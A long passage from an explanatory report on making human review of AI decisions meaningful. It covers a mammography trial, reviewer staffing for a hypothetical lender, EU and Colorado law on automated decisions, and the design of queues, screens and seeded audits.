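The trial also compared the new method with the one it would replace. Two radiologists read every scan in MASAI's control group, a demanding standard, whereas Meta's models had to beat reviewers who may have been in a hurry. The researchers judged the AI and radiologists together by the women's outcomes, so the results reflect any mistakes radiologists made because they trusted the AI.

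The early cervical trials also compared software-assisted reading with manual reading, and the software improved the detection of some abnormalities. But the FDA then allowed a higher daily workload than the screeners in those trials had reached.

### Limits of the trial

Every mammogram in MASAI still had at least one human reader, so the trial doesn't support leaving scans to AI alone. Removing that reader would remove the last chance for a person to notice an error. Most of the lender's decisions, like most moderation decisions and bank alerts, already have only one reviewer. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads a mammogram, so American hospitals couldn't save 44% of readings by dropping a second reader either.

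The AI system also did two jobs, choosing the number of readers and marking suspicious areas, and the results don't show how much each contributed. A hospital that bought the risk scores without the marks would be using an arrangement that nobody tested in this trial.

Relying too much on AI is particularly dangerous when only one radiologist reads each scan. If the system gives a scan a low score and marks nothing, the radiologist has two reasons to expect a healthy breast, but both come from the same system. Even experienced professionals in Rosbach and colleagues' pathology experiment sometimes followed wrong AI advice. MASAI's outcomes suggest that such mistakes did not outweigh the benefits of AI support among the radiologists who took part. But they can't show how well the same radiologists would read scans after ten years of using AI, especially if they seldom practised without it.

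In early 2026, MASAI was still the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening with published results, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*. The trial took place in one country, and results could differ with a later version of the AI system or scans from a different population.

Hospitals also have to decide how to use the time they save. Jessie Gommers, the lead author, said the results could justify using AI to ease radiologists' workloads and free them for other clinical tasks, which might shorten patients' waiting times (reported in AJMC, 2026). If a hospital instead employed so few radiologists that they had to hurry, it would be combining the tested reduction in reading with faster reading, which is untested.

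### A similar test for the lender

Suppose the lender had all 19 reviewers and wanted to know whether it could stop reviewing the 336 decisions a day with the lowest risk scores. It could test this by randomly assigning applications to the old process or the new one. Nobody would catch the errors in the unreviewed decisions, so the new process could catch as many errors as the old one only if reviewers caught more in the decisions they still reviewed. The lender's AI system might help them by marking suspicious figures, much as the radiologists' system marked suspicious areas.

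Outcomes are harder to measure in lending because wrongful refusals, unlike most missed cancers, don't become apparent later. The lender would again need experienced staff to decide cases from scratch, this time with cases from both groups and without knowing which process had handled each one.

Full review misses 5.6 errors in 600 decisions, or 0.93%. To rule out an increase of more than half in this error rate, the lender would need about 5,250 decisions in each group, assuming the two processes are equally good (with a one-sided 5% test and 80% power). Deciding all 10,500 again from scratch at 8 minutes each would take 1,400 hours, or about 318 reviewer-days, and cost about $102,000 at $320 a day. Cutting the team from 19 to 8 would save $880,000 a year, so the lender could afford the test. It would have to repeat at least part of the test whenever a new version of the AI system changed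 which decisions counted as low-risk.

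## What the law says about reviewers' time: Europe and Colorado

The US limit on cervical slides is unusual because it gives a number. The general laws on automated decisions in Europe and Colorado don't specify how many minutes a review must take. Time matters under these laws because it helps show whether a person really made the decision. If the reviewer's part was a formality, the decision can legally count as automated, and the company has more obligations to the person affected.

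### When a reviewed decision still counts as automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly serious way. One example in the preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A company may still make such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

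Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, last revised in 2018, a company can't avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "approve" on everything. Human oversight has to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The lender's reviewers can hardly do that if they don't have time to open the bank statements.

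In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union applied Article 22 to SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court relied on a German court's finding that a low score almost always led to a refusal. It looked at how far the score determined the outcome and did not examine how long the lender's staff had spent on the file.

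Uber deactivated the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud, and said that a specialist team had reviewed the cases. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber hadn't shown the team's role to be much more than symbolic. Uber had not made clear, for example, what qualifications and knowledge the team's employees had.

Agreement between reviewers and software is weak evidence of careful review on its own, because the hypothetical lender's reviewers would approve nearly all decisions whether or not they hurried. Records of how long reviewers spent and which documents they opened would be stronger evidence in court, and after the Uber ruling a company should expect to have to produce them.

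### Regulators on time and workload

In September 2025 the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, published a paper on human oversight of automated decisions. The paper warns against assuming that human reviewers will correct a system's mistakes just because they are part of the process. It cites the example of Polish job centres, where workload discouraged staff from overriding the software.

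From 2014, software in these job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Staff could change the profile, and *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, Panoptykon Foundation, 2015) reported that they did so in 0.58% of cases, or about one in 170. At that rate, the lender's reviewers would change three or four of their 600 daily decisions, although 28 are wrong.

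The Polish figure doesn't show how many profiles were wrong, so we can't tell how many errors staff missed. Workload may have been only one reason for the low rate, since staff may also have trusted the software or worried about what their supervisors would think. The example is evidence that staff can have the power to override and almost never use it, but it is weaker evidence of how much more often they would have used it with extra time.

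In its guidance on meaningful human intervention, the Dutch data protection authority also warns that time pressure or an unclear screen may change an employee's decision. Staffing and screen design are therefore part of the legal question, along with the reviewer's formal powers.

The United Kingdom rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision with no meaningful human involvement now counts as solely automated. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, warns in its guidance on AI and data protection that if reviewers routinely agree with an AI system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may count as solely automated. The second condition protects careful reviewers who routinely agree with a system because it is accurate, if they keep some record of what they did.

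None of these regulators says how many minutes a review should take, and their guidance isn't law, so a court could accept a short review that a regulator would criticise. But a company that ignored published warnings about workload would find it harder to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the problem.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the companies that make high-risk AI systems and the organisations that use them. The Act classes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud, so the invented lender's system would be covered if it operated in the EU.

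Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database, at least two competent people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The article doesn't set a minimum review time for any use.

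Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Of these terms, "support" most plausibly includes time. A regulator could reasonably argue that the lender doesn't support its reviewers if it gives them 3.5 minutes for a task that takes 8, but the lender could reply that the Act doesn't specify how long a review should take.

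Because responsibility is divided in this way, the maker designs the screen without knowing how many cases each customer will send to a reviewer, and the customer may decide on staffing without knowing how long a proper check takes. The maker's instructions could help, because the customer must follow them and they must describe the measures for human oversight. If the lender's supplier wrote that testers had needed 8 minutes a file to find 80% of errors, the lender would have trouble defending a plan based on 3.5 minutes. But a supplier has little commercial reason to include such a figure, because it would make the system look more expensive to run.

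These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, including credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime.

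### Colorado presumes that a visible score mattered

Colorado's rules address reviewers' time. In May 2026 the Colorado General Assembly passed SB 26-189, which replaces a broader AI law from 2024. The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people, including those on jobs, housing, loans and insurance. A company that uses such a tool must tell people beforehand, explain unfavourable outcomes and offer ways to correct personal data and obtain human review.

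Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) explains that the law applies to a company whenever the tool's output is more than a trivial factor in the outcome, even if a person makes the final decision. The law doesn't cover tools that only summarise, translate or organise information for a human reader.

Colorado's Department of Law adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter article for recruiters, quotes the adopted text. Under Rule 6.2, a score, rank, classification or recommendation about a person is presumed to have materially influenced the decision if the company reviewed it "before or during the decision-making process". Under the interim October draft, the presumption applied only if the decision also matched the tool's output, according to National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules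 Come Into Focus* (2026).

Under the rules, the company can rebut the presumption with evidence that the person who decided independently reviewed substantial information other than the AI output, had the authority and expertise to carry out that review, and "had the time reasonably necessary" to do so. A decision that went against the output also counts as evidence.

In one example from the rules, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and sees each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it if the manager can provide evidence of the review. If the manager simply hires the top name on the AI's list, the employer can't rebut the presumption.

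The same presumption would cover all 600 of the lender's daily decisions if its reviewers saw the AI system's answer on their screens. When that answer is correct, the lender has no disagreement to point to, so in most cases it would need evidence of the reviewer's work. It might have enough if the reviewer spent 8 minutes on the file and checked the applicant's bank statements, but not if the reviewer had 3.5 minutes and never opened them.

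The phrase "reasonably necessary" is flexible, which is sensible when some files take 4 minutes and others 44. It also means the lender has to show what a competent review requires. The average handling time of its existing team would be poor evidence, since hurried reviewers record short times.

A hurried review doesn't break the rule on time. If the lender can't rebut the presumption, though, it has to meet the law's other duties, such as sending notices and offering review to people it refuses. Meeting those duties may well cost less than the extra $3,520 a day for a full team of 19, so companies with the most rushed reviewers may accept that the law covers them and leave the reviews as they are.

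A company also can't avoid the law by hiding the score from the reviewer and using it to decide which files the reviewer sees. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) notes that a tool may materially influence a decision if the company uses its output to filter or narrow the information considered. A routing rule that hides strong applicants from a hiring manager could count as material influence, however long the manager spends on the rest.

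### Review at the applicant's request

Separate rules apply after an unfavourable decision. According to Staney's summary of the adopted rules, the company has 30 days to send an explanation of the outcome and the tool's role in it, and 15 days to answer a request for more information. If the person asks for human review, the company must confirm the request within 10 days and complete the review within 45, and AI "may not assist" in the review.

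According to Duane Morris' *Colorado's Proposed Rules Require Meaningful Human Review And Reconsideration Of Employment Decisions* (2026), the company must designate a reviewer with authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The ban on AI assistance also prevents a second AI-generated answer from anchoring the reviewer, who may already know the first decision.

A company needs to plan for these cases separately because they take longer. Suppose the lender refuses 200 of its 600 applicants a day, and one in ten of those refused asks for review. If a fresh review without AI takes 30 minutes, the 20 requests need 10 hours of reviewer time a day. At 4.4 hours a day per reviewer, the lender would need three more reviewers at work.

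If the lender gave the extra work to its existing 8 reviewers, they would have 25.2 hours left for the original 600 decisions, or about 2.5 minutes each instead of 3.5. The first reviews would then catch fewer errors, and more people would have good reason to ask for a second review. The 45-day limit lets the lender spread out a sudden rush of requests, but it doesn't help if reviewers are short of time every day.

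A company doesn't have to grant every request, because the statute requires human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which leaves room to refuse because of cost. The adopted rules specify when a company may decline and expressly cover loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*.

A reviewer costs the lender $320 a day and has 4.4 hours for cases, so a half-hour review costs about $36. A lender could hardly call that unreasonable for a mortgage, but it could exceed the profit on a small instalment plan. The total across all applicants may be large, but a lender that makes thousands of decisions also earns money from thousands of loans, so volume alone is a weak reason to refuse reviews.

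### The xAI lawsuit and the hold on enforcement

The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the rules were not yet final in early December 2026. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), the Attorney General first has to issue a formal opinion on them. The department then files the rules and the opinion with the Secretary of State, and the rules become final 20 days after publication.

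A lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI may delay enforcement further. xAI sued in April over the 2024 law, arguing that the law violated free speech and equal protection, was too vague, and regulated business outside Colorado (Cahill, 2026, *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*). These claims concerned AI developers' duties and the law's treatment of discrimination, so they had little to do with how long reviewers spend on a case.

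Later that month, a federal magistrate judge put enforcement on hold at the request of both sides, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado’s unprecedented AI law can’t be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026). The hold also covers laws that replace the 2024 one. xAI has 28 days after the rules' adoption to ask the court to block the new law. If that period began on 19 November, it would end on 17 December. The Attorney General can't enforce the law until 14 days after the court rules on that request.

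Even after that, only the Attorney General can enforce the law. Companies have 60 days to correct a violation, and the law gives applicants no new right to sue. A missing notice is easy to correct in that time, but inadequate staffing is harder because the lender would have to recruit and train people. The decisions its hurried reviewers had already made would also stand unless the lender reopened them.

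### Objections from business and consumer groups

Businesses object to the timetable and to the breadth of the presumption. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, says companies should have at least 12 months after the final rules are published. The Attorney General had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw points out that this doesn't bind future enforcement. He also complains that the department published no estimate of compliance costs. The complaint about time is fair for any company that has to hire reviewers, since the start date is six weeks after adoption.

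In comments on the August draft, the American Financial Services Association, a lenders' group, objected that the evidence for rebutting the presumption assumes a human decision-maker (AFSA, 2026). In high-volume lending, a documented policy rule often determines the outcome. If a lender refuses everyone below a certain income, the AI score may make no difference, and no reviewer's time is involved. This is a good argument for accepting other evidence, such as proof that the income rule would have produced the same refusal without the score, but not for treating a hurried human review as independent.

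Consumer groups wanted stronger rules. EPIC, a privacy organisation, filed joint comments with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's group Fairplay, and testified at the hearing on 26 October. According to Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026), consumer advocates warned against changes that would weaken people's rights, and some participants supported the presumption.

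Another question at the hearing was whether to judge a review by its quality and independence or by whether it changes the outcome. Judging it by the outcome would be a mistake, because a reviewer who carefully confirms a correct refusal has done the job, and a company required to show a certain number of reversals could reverse a few decisions at random. However, a review process that never changes a decision over many cases deserves a closer look, as the Polish figure shows.

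### Can oversight rules legitimise bad systems?

Ben Green makes a more basic criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that require or encourage human oversight and found that they rely on people to do things that research suggests they can't do reliably, such as spotting and correcting a bad recommendation. He argues that these policies therefore give governments a reason to adopt flawed systems while offering false reassurance that someone will catch the mistakes. They can also shift blame from the officials who chose the system to the employee who failed to correct its mistakes.

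Green argues that an agency wanting to use an algorithm should first justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public should then have a chance to examine and approve the plan.

Oversight sometimes works, but even these successes support Green's demand for evidence, because researchers measured how well people performed under particular conditions. In the Swedish breast screening trial, radiologists supported by AI found more cancers than two radiologists working without it, and patent examiners made better decisions about some drug patents after they got more time. A law that requires only a qualified person doesn't set such conditions, so an employer could comply with it even if the same radiologist had to read scans twice as fast.

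Another reply is that human review can correct mistakes in individual cases, which better testing of the system can't. An applicant whose income the AI system has misread needs someone who can look at the bank statement and reverse the refusal, even if the system is accurate on average. Green's argument is compatible with keeping that reviewer, but it counts against using the reviewer to justify a system that makes many mistakes, particularly if the reviewer has no time to find them.

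The AI Act is less open to this criticism than a law that relied on oversight alone, because it also sets requirements for accuracy, risk management and testing. Johann Laux's *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) proposes institutional checks, such as collective decisions and limited terms, to guard against unreliable overseers. These checks would also take reviewers' time. If the lender had two people decide every file together at 8 minutes each, it would need 37 reviewers at work instead of 19.

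Green wrote about governments, which can often impose a decision on someone who has no alternative. The argument is somewhat weaker for private companies, because a refused loan applicant may be able to try another bank, but the difference is small if several banks buy the same system.

### Records of adequate time

To show that its reviewers had enough time, a company needs evidence about individual cases and about the overall workload. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment that graduate student Kerry Thornhill filed on the Colorado rules, proposes keeping records of what reviewers actually considered. The lender could combine these records with the figures it already needs for staffing.

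| Record | What it helps to show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cases and available hours for each reviewer, by day | The highest possible average time per case | Hides how the reviewer divided the time |
| Documents the reviewer opened and when | Whether the reviewer reached the evidence | An open document may go unread |
| A short reason that cites a fact in the file | Independent analysis of the case | Reviewers can paste in a stock reason |
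| Timed full checks of easy and difficult cases | How long the task requires | Hurried staff produce short times |
| Catch rate on seeded test cases | Whether reviewers find errors at their usual pace | Doesn't prove that they read a particular file |

The lender should keep these records for both refusals and approvals. It should set the required time before a dispute arises, because a time study commissioned after a complaint would be easy to attack. It should also record interruptions and the cases reviewers passed to someone else, since both affect how much time was available.

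A legal minimum of 8 minutes a file would be simpler to enforce, but reviewers could meet it by leaving each file open on the screen. If they opened several files at once, each timer could show 8 minutes when the reviewer had spent far less on each file. An inspector could detect this from the daily totals. If 8 reviewers share 600 decisions, each handles 75 files in 5.5 available hours, an average of at most 4.4 minutes a file.

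The totals wouldn't show whether a reviewer who had enough time spent it looking at something else. If the software required a mouse movement every few seconds, people would just learn to move the mouse. Seeded test cases would be more useful, because a reviewer who left the file open for 8 minutes without reading it would miss the misread income on the bank statement.

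## Designing queues and screens around what reviewers can handle

If the lender's 8 reviewers are short of time and it can't hire 11 more, it has to decide which files they open, what happens to the other files and what the reviewers see on their screens.

### Ranking cases by the harm a minute of review prevents

A team that can't check everything should spend its time where it prevents the most harm. The lender can estimate this for each AI decision as

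priority = (chance of an error × catch rate × cost of the error) / minutes of review

Reviewers set aside some of their hours for a random audit of cases they would otherwise skip, and use the rest to work down the list from the top.

Suppose the lender's AI system gives every decision a risk score, and past checks have shown how often decisions with each score are wrong. To keep the example simple, assume every error costs the same and every full check takes 8 minutes.

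| Risk score | Decisions a day | Share wrong | Errors a day | Errors caught per hour of full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 15% | 15 | 0.90 |
| Medium | 200 | 5% | 10 | 0.30 |
| Low | 300 | 1% | 3 | 0.06 |

The 8 reviewers have time for 264 full checks. If they check all 100 high-risk decisions, 140 of the medium-risk ones and 24 drawn at random from the remaining 360, they catch about 18 of the 28 errors. If they hurry through all 600, they catch 11.2, while a full team of 19 would catch 22.4. A good ranking makes up about 60% of that difference without new hires. Using the 24 random checks on medium-risk decisions instead would catch only 0.6 more errors a day.

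Review time matters when some files take longer than others. Reviewing a high-risk file that takes 44 minutes catches about 0.16 errors per hour, roughly half as many as reviewing an ordinary medium-risk file. A strict ranking by errors caught per hour would push the long file down the list, and self-employed applicants, whose accounts take longest to read, might never get a review. The lender can prevent this by reserving some hours for long files. It also has to include applicants' losses in the cost of an error, or wrongful refusals will rank last.

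### When the risk scores are wrong

If the scores were unrelated to the real errors, the 264 checks would include about 12 errors, and reviewers would catch 9.9 of them, fewer than they would catch by hurrying. The lender's usual reports would look normal, but the random audit would expose the problem. Over 20 working days, reviewers audit 480 files that the ranking would have skipped. They should find about 6 errors in these files if the scores are right, but about 18 if the scores are useless.

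An AI system's own confidence can be a very poor risk score. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) tested rules for deciding whether to release a language model's answer or send it to a human expert. They had two small models answer each question 20 times and measured confidence by how many answers matched. This measure was a useful guide to accuracy on two sets of maths problems but nearly useless on medical exam questions. Even when all 20 answers to a medical question matched, one model was right 79% of the time and the other 68%.

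Saketos and colleagues compared the rules by their regret, meaning how much worse each did than the best rule available to someone who already knows how accurate each confidence level is. On the medical questions, a rule that assumed the confidence scores were accurate had 20 to 65 times the regret of the best learning rule, which used the experts' answers to correct the scores. On the maths problems, assuming the scores were accurate worked fairly well.

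Learning from experts is difficult because nobody finds out whether an unreviewed answer was right. If a few early answers at one confidence level happen to be correct, a rule that relies on them stops sending similar answers to experts, and nobody discovers that the early results were luck. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by assuming the lowest accuracy the evidence allows until experts have checked enough answers. The lender's random audit is a simpler way to avoid the problem.

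Ranking isn't an option where the law requires a person to review every case, as Arizona law does for medical-necessity denials. If a law required review of the lender's 200 daily refusals, those reviews would take 26.7 of the 35.2 available hours and leave time for 64 of the 400 approvals. If the law covered all 600 decisions, the lender would have to hire, accept fewer applications or make people wait.

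Sampling, even where the law allows it, doesn't protect people whose cases fall outside the sample. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) warns that errors in those cases may go unnoticed, especially if the system does worse for some groups. It recommends samples that represent different groups and include more of the risky and low-confidence cases.

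### Routing with a limit for each reviewer

The calculation so far treats the 8 reviewers as interchangeable, but one may be better at business accounts and another may be on holiday. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) describes a routing method built at Feedzai, a fraud-detection software company, for teams like this.

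The method first uses past decisions to estimate how likely the AI system and each analyst are to classify a case correctly. It can learn from records in which only one person judged each case, which is often all a company has. An optimisation program then assigns a whole batch of cases at once, keeping the expected cost of errors low without exceeding anyone's limit. Without limits, an analyst who was better than everyone else at everything would get every case. Managers can change the limits for each batch to allow for holidays and shifts.

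Alves and colleagues tested the method on a public set of one million artificial bank account applications. The applications were modelled on real ones, and 1.1% were fraudulent. They were reviewed by teams of nine simulated analysts whose errors depended on the details of the case. Across six scenarios with different alert volumes and costs, the method reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. It clearly beat the main rival method in five scenarios. In the sixth, the comparison was inconclusive, and the method did no better than assigning cases at random.

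Artificial analysts don't get tired or rush when their queue grows, so the size of the gain in a real team is unknown. The limits also count cases, so an analyst with the 30 hardest files would have the same official load as a colleague with the 30 easiest. The lender should set its limits in minutes instead.

Alves and colleagues point out that such a system could make the best analyst look worse than her colleagues by sending her the hardest cases. They suggest giving everyone some randomly chosen cases and judging performance on those. They also advise against training the AI system to specialise in the cases it expects to decide alone, because it would then do badly on the other cases when reviewers were absent.

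Other researchers have also modeled the queue. In the standard models, asking a person carries a fixed penalty and brings an immediate answer. In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) instead model a moderation team that answers late when it is busy, which also delays the software's learning. In the model by Saketos and colleagues, the best rule becomes more selective as the queue grows, sending experts only the least reliable answers. In simulations where the experts could handle about a third of the questions, rules that accounted for the queue generally did much better than rules that ignored it.

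That result depends heavily on the assumed costs. The main simulations set the cost of an expert's review at a quarter of the cost of a wrong answer, plus a charge for waiting. With those costs, the ideal rule is never to send an expert an answer that is at least 70% likely to be right, even when the queue is empty. None of the lender's decisions would reach a reviewer, since even the high-risk ones are right 85% of the time. A lender whose full check costs about $10 and whose errors cost applicants $2,000 needs a very different threshold. The simulations also assumed that experts never make mistakes.

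### A rule for backlogs

Sending fewer cases to people keeps waits short by letting more errors through. Reviewers may also check less on their own initiative when the queue is long. A backlog rule protects the check and makes the AI system wait instead. The lender could write its rule like this:

1. Derive the maximum queue from a promise about waiting times. If the lender promises to review every decision within one working day, its 8 reviewers can have at most 264 cases in the queue.
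2. At half the maximum, or 132 cases, the AI system slows to half speed and a manager looks for extra staff.
3. At 264 cases, the system holds all new decisions, and the lender tells applicants how long they should expect to wait.
4. Urgent applications, such as those from people about to buy a house, go to loan officers who decide them by hand.
5. The system restarts only when the queue has fallen to 66, so that it doesn't keep switching on and off.
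6. Only a named person who isn't responsible for output targets may suspend the rule, and the lender records every suspension.

A decision should stay pending until a reviewer answers it, and the software must not treat a lack of response as approval. If it released any decision that had waited 24 hours, the busiest weeks would produce the most unchecked decisions, and the records might show them as reviewed. Where waiting is dangerous, the organisation should choose a safe default in advance and, whenever that default is used, record that no one reviewed the case.

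Manual processing needs its own staff. Bartolucci and Vivo show that AI relieves an overloaded team only if reviewing its work and repairing the errors reviewers miss take people less time than doing the task by hand. If a loan decision takes 30 minutes by hand, the lender's 8 reviewers together could make only 70 a day. Moving them to manual work would make the backlog worse unless repairing the AI system's mistakes took up all the time saved by reviewing decisions instead of making them by hand.

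With 8 reviewers, the rule would take effect on the first day. Applications arrive at 75 an hour and reviewers finish 33, so the queue would pass 132 just over three hours in. Slowing the AI system would then move much of the wait to applications it hadn't processed yet, and the lender would have to count those too. The rule can't fix a permanent staff shortage, but it stops managers from hiding one by shortening reviews. A team of 19 can finish 627 cases a day at the planned utilisation and about 780 with every available minute filled, so only an unusual rush would trigger the rule's limits.

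An institution that receives work from outsiders can also limit how much each of them submits. According to Naito, the preprint server arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month in 2026. Naito proposes making people wait if they want to submit more than the cap allows. In simulations with assumed growth rates, this postponed overload by a median of three years compared with only adding reviewer capacity. The advantage disappeared in most runs if the effect on workload wore off within about six years.

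### What reviewers see on the screen

The simplest improvement is to put the evidence in one place. If finding and opening documents takes 2 of the 8 minutes and a better screen cuts that to 30 seconds, a full check takes 6.5 minutes. The 8 reviewers could then complete about 325 checks a day instead of 264. The income figure that the AI system extracted should appear next to the page it came from, but reviewers also need the whole file, because the system may have missed the relevant page.

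In the 2025 workshops run by Faas and colleagues, the twelve participants checked the AI system's marking and then designed paper prototypes of a better screen. They wanted to understand their role and the AI's abilities, to contribute something meaningful, and to exchange views with colleagues. They preferred to look for the system's typical mistakes and borderline marks rather than check every answer. Some also liked to focus on answers that were easy and enjoyable to mark, which is a good reason not to let reviewers pick their own cases.

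Faas and colleagues combined these results with a theory of job design to make twelve recommendations for screens. According to the theory, good work is stimulating, builds mastery, allows autonomy, involves other people and makes tolerable demands. The workshops provide useful evidence of what reviewers want, but paper prototypes can't show whether reviewers would catch more errors.

Participants wanted to see how the AI system reaches its decisions, but such explanations need particular care. The European Union paper cites one study in which simple explanations reduced overreliance on AI when tasks were hard, and another in which explanations increased it.

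Reviewers could record their own judgment before they see the AI's. The European Union paper says this can reduce automation bias and cites research on radiology. But in the experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, people under time pressure were faster and about as accurate when they saw the AI's advice first. The lender should test both orders before choosing one. It could also initially hide the AI's answer in only the 24 randomly chosen files. This would add little work and would show how often reviewers abandon their own answer once they see the system's.

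Approving and rejecting should take equal effort. If approval takes one click and rejection takes a three-minute form, a reviewer who corrects three files spends 9 minutes on forms, longer than a full check takes. The lender could ask for one sentence citing a fact from the file, whether the reviewer approves or rejects. At 20 seconds a file, that would take 11 minutes a day. The European Union paper says that even the colours on a screen can lead people to accept a decision hastily, though it cites no experiment on this. The case for equal effort also rests mainly on reasoning about incentives. Patent examiners must justify refusals but not grants, but researchers haven't measured how much that rule alone affects their decisions.

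There is some experimental evidence against countdown clocks. In Rosbach and colleagues' study, pathologists moved closer to the AI system's estimates when they had a 10-second countdown. That countdown was a real deadline, so a clock that only shows elapsed time may do less harm. But the lender can record handle times in the background, so it has little reason to show reviewers a clock.

Showing reviewers their remaining workload could help them pace themselves and ask for help early. It could also make them hurry, since a long queue causes reviewers to check less in Bartolucci and Vivo's model. Showing "12 files left today" is probably safer than showing that 1,680 applications are waiting, but the lender would have to test this guess.

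The case for breaks is stronger, although the evidence doesn't show how often people need them. The cytology task force recommended breaks away from the microscope. The testers in Anthropic's experiment refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session, which may be a sign of approval fatigue. The lender's plan leaves 2.5 hours of each shift free of cases. The lender could use some of that time for breaks spread across the shift and compare the catch rate before and after them.

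Reviewers may still go along with a bad decision if they think their employer wants it. The European Union paper describes field experiments on hiring and lending that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,400 professionals. Participants were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias than from one that wasn't, and they tended to put the company's interests before fairness.

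### Seeded test cases

Airport security offers a model for seeded test cases. Threat image projection software adds realistic but fictional dangerous items to X-ray images of baggage at unpredictable times, then immediately shows screeners whether they caught them. The European Union paper recommends the technique for keeping people alert, but gives no figures on how well it works. The immediate feedback is similar to the feedback in the practice sessions that helped people find rare targets in Wolfe and colleagues' experiments.

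If each of the lender's 8 reviewers received two seeded errors a day, the tests would use about 6% of their time. After 20 working days, the lender would have 320 results, enough to estimate a team catch rate of 80% to within about 4 percentage points. For one reviewer it would have only 40 results and a margin of about 12 points, so it shouldn't rank individuals by their monthly scores. The lender also needs some seeded files in which the AI's decision is right, to measure wrongful overrides. The software must remove every seeded file before a letter goes out.

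Seeded cases can make reviewers look better than they are. Reviewers may recognise a test by its odd formatting, or hear from a colleague that the applicant is made up. The lender also has to build its tests from the kinds of error it already knows, so a reviewer could catch nine in ten of them and still miss a new kind of forgery. The lender can base new tests on errors found through the random audit and complaints.

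The tests also make errors more common. In the ranked queue, two tests a day per reviewer would raise the share of files with an error from about one in 12 to one in 7. The higher share may help reviewers stay alert, but if it does, the measured catch rate applies only while the tests continue.

### How the usual figures mislead

The table compares the lender's three plans, assuming that reviewers overturn only wrong decisions.

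| | 8 reviewers hurry through all 600 | 8 reviewers fully check 264 | 19 reviewers fully check all 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handle time | 3.5 minutes | 8 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Override rate | 1.9% | 6.8% | 3.7% |
| Catch rate in reviewed cases | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| Catch rate in all cases | 40% | 64% | 80% |

The 264 ranked checks have the highest override rate because the ranking fills the queue with doubtful files, even though the full team catches more errors. Managers should therefore compare override rates only between similar files. Reviewers who catch 80% of errors should overturn about 12% of high-risk decisions and 4% of medium-risk ones.

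A very low override rate is ambiguous. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. As the European Union paper notes, this could mean that officers trusted the tool or that they weren't using independent judgment.

The lender should also report the catch rate for all decisions, because managers can keep cases out of the queue, as they did at the two banks.

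Average handle time is useful only if the lender separates easy files from difficult ones. The lender should classify files by facts available before the review, such as the number of documents, because slow reviewers could otherwise call more of their files difficult. It should also include the time spent on later corrections, as Bartolucci and Vivo recommend for studies of AI productivity. If a review takes 3.5 minutes but one file in 20 later needs 40 minutes of corrections, the average is 5.5 minutes per file.

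Targets can make review ineffective even when staff have the power to stop a wrong decision. From 2016 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent out debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without reviewing them properly. The European Union paper attributes this partly to internal policies and performance targets that put the number of notices ahead of their accuracy.

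### One person supervising several systems

Some reviewers supervise AI systems that keep running, instead of working through a queue of finished decisions. A developer may have several coding agents at work, each of which stops when it needs help. The number of systems that one person can look after is called the fan-out:

fan-out = (time a system runs unattended / time each intervention takes) + 1

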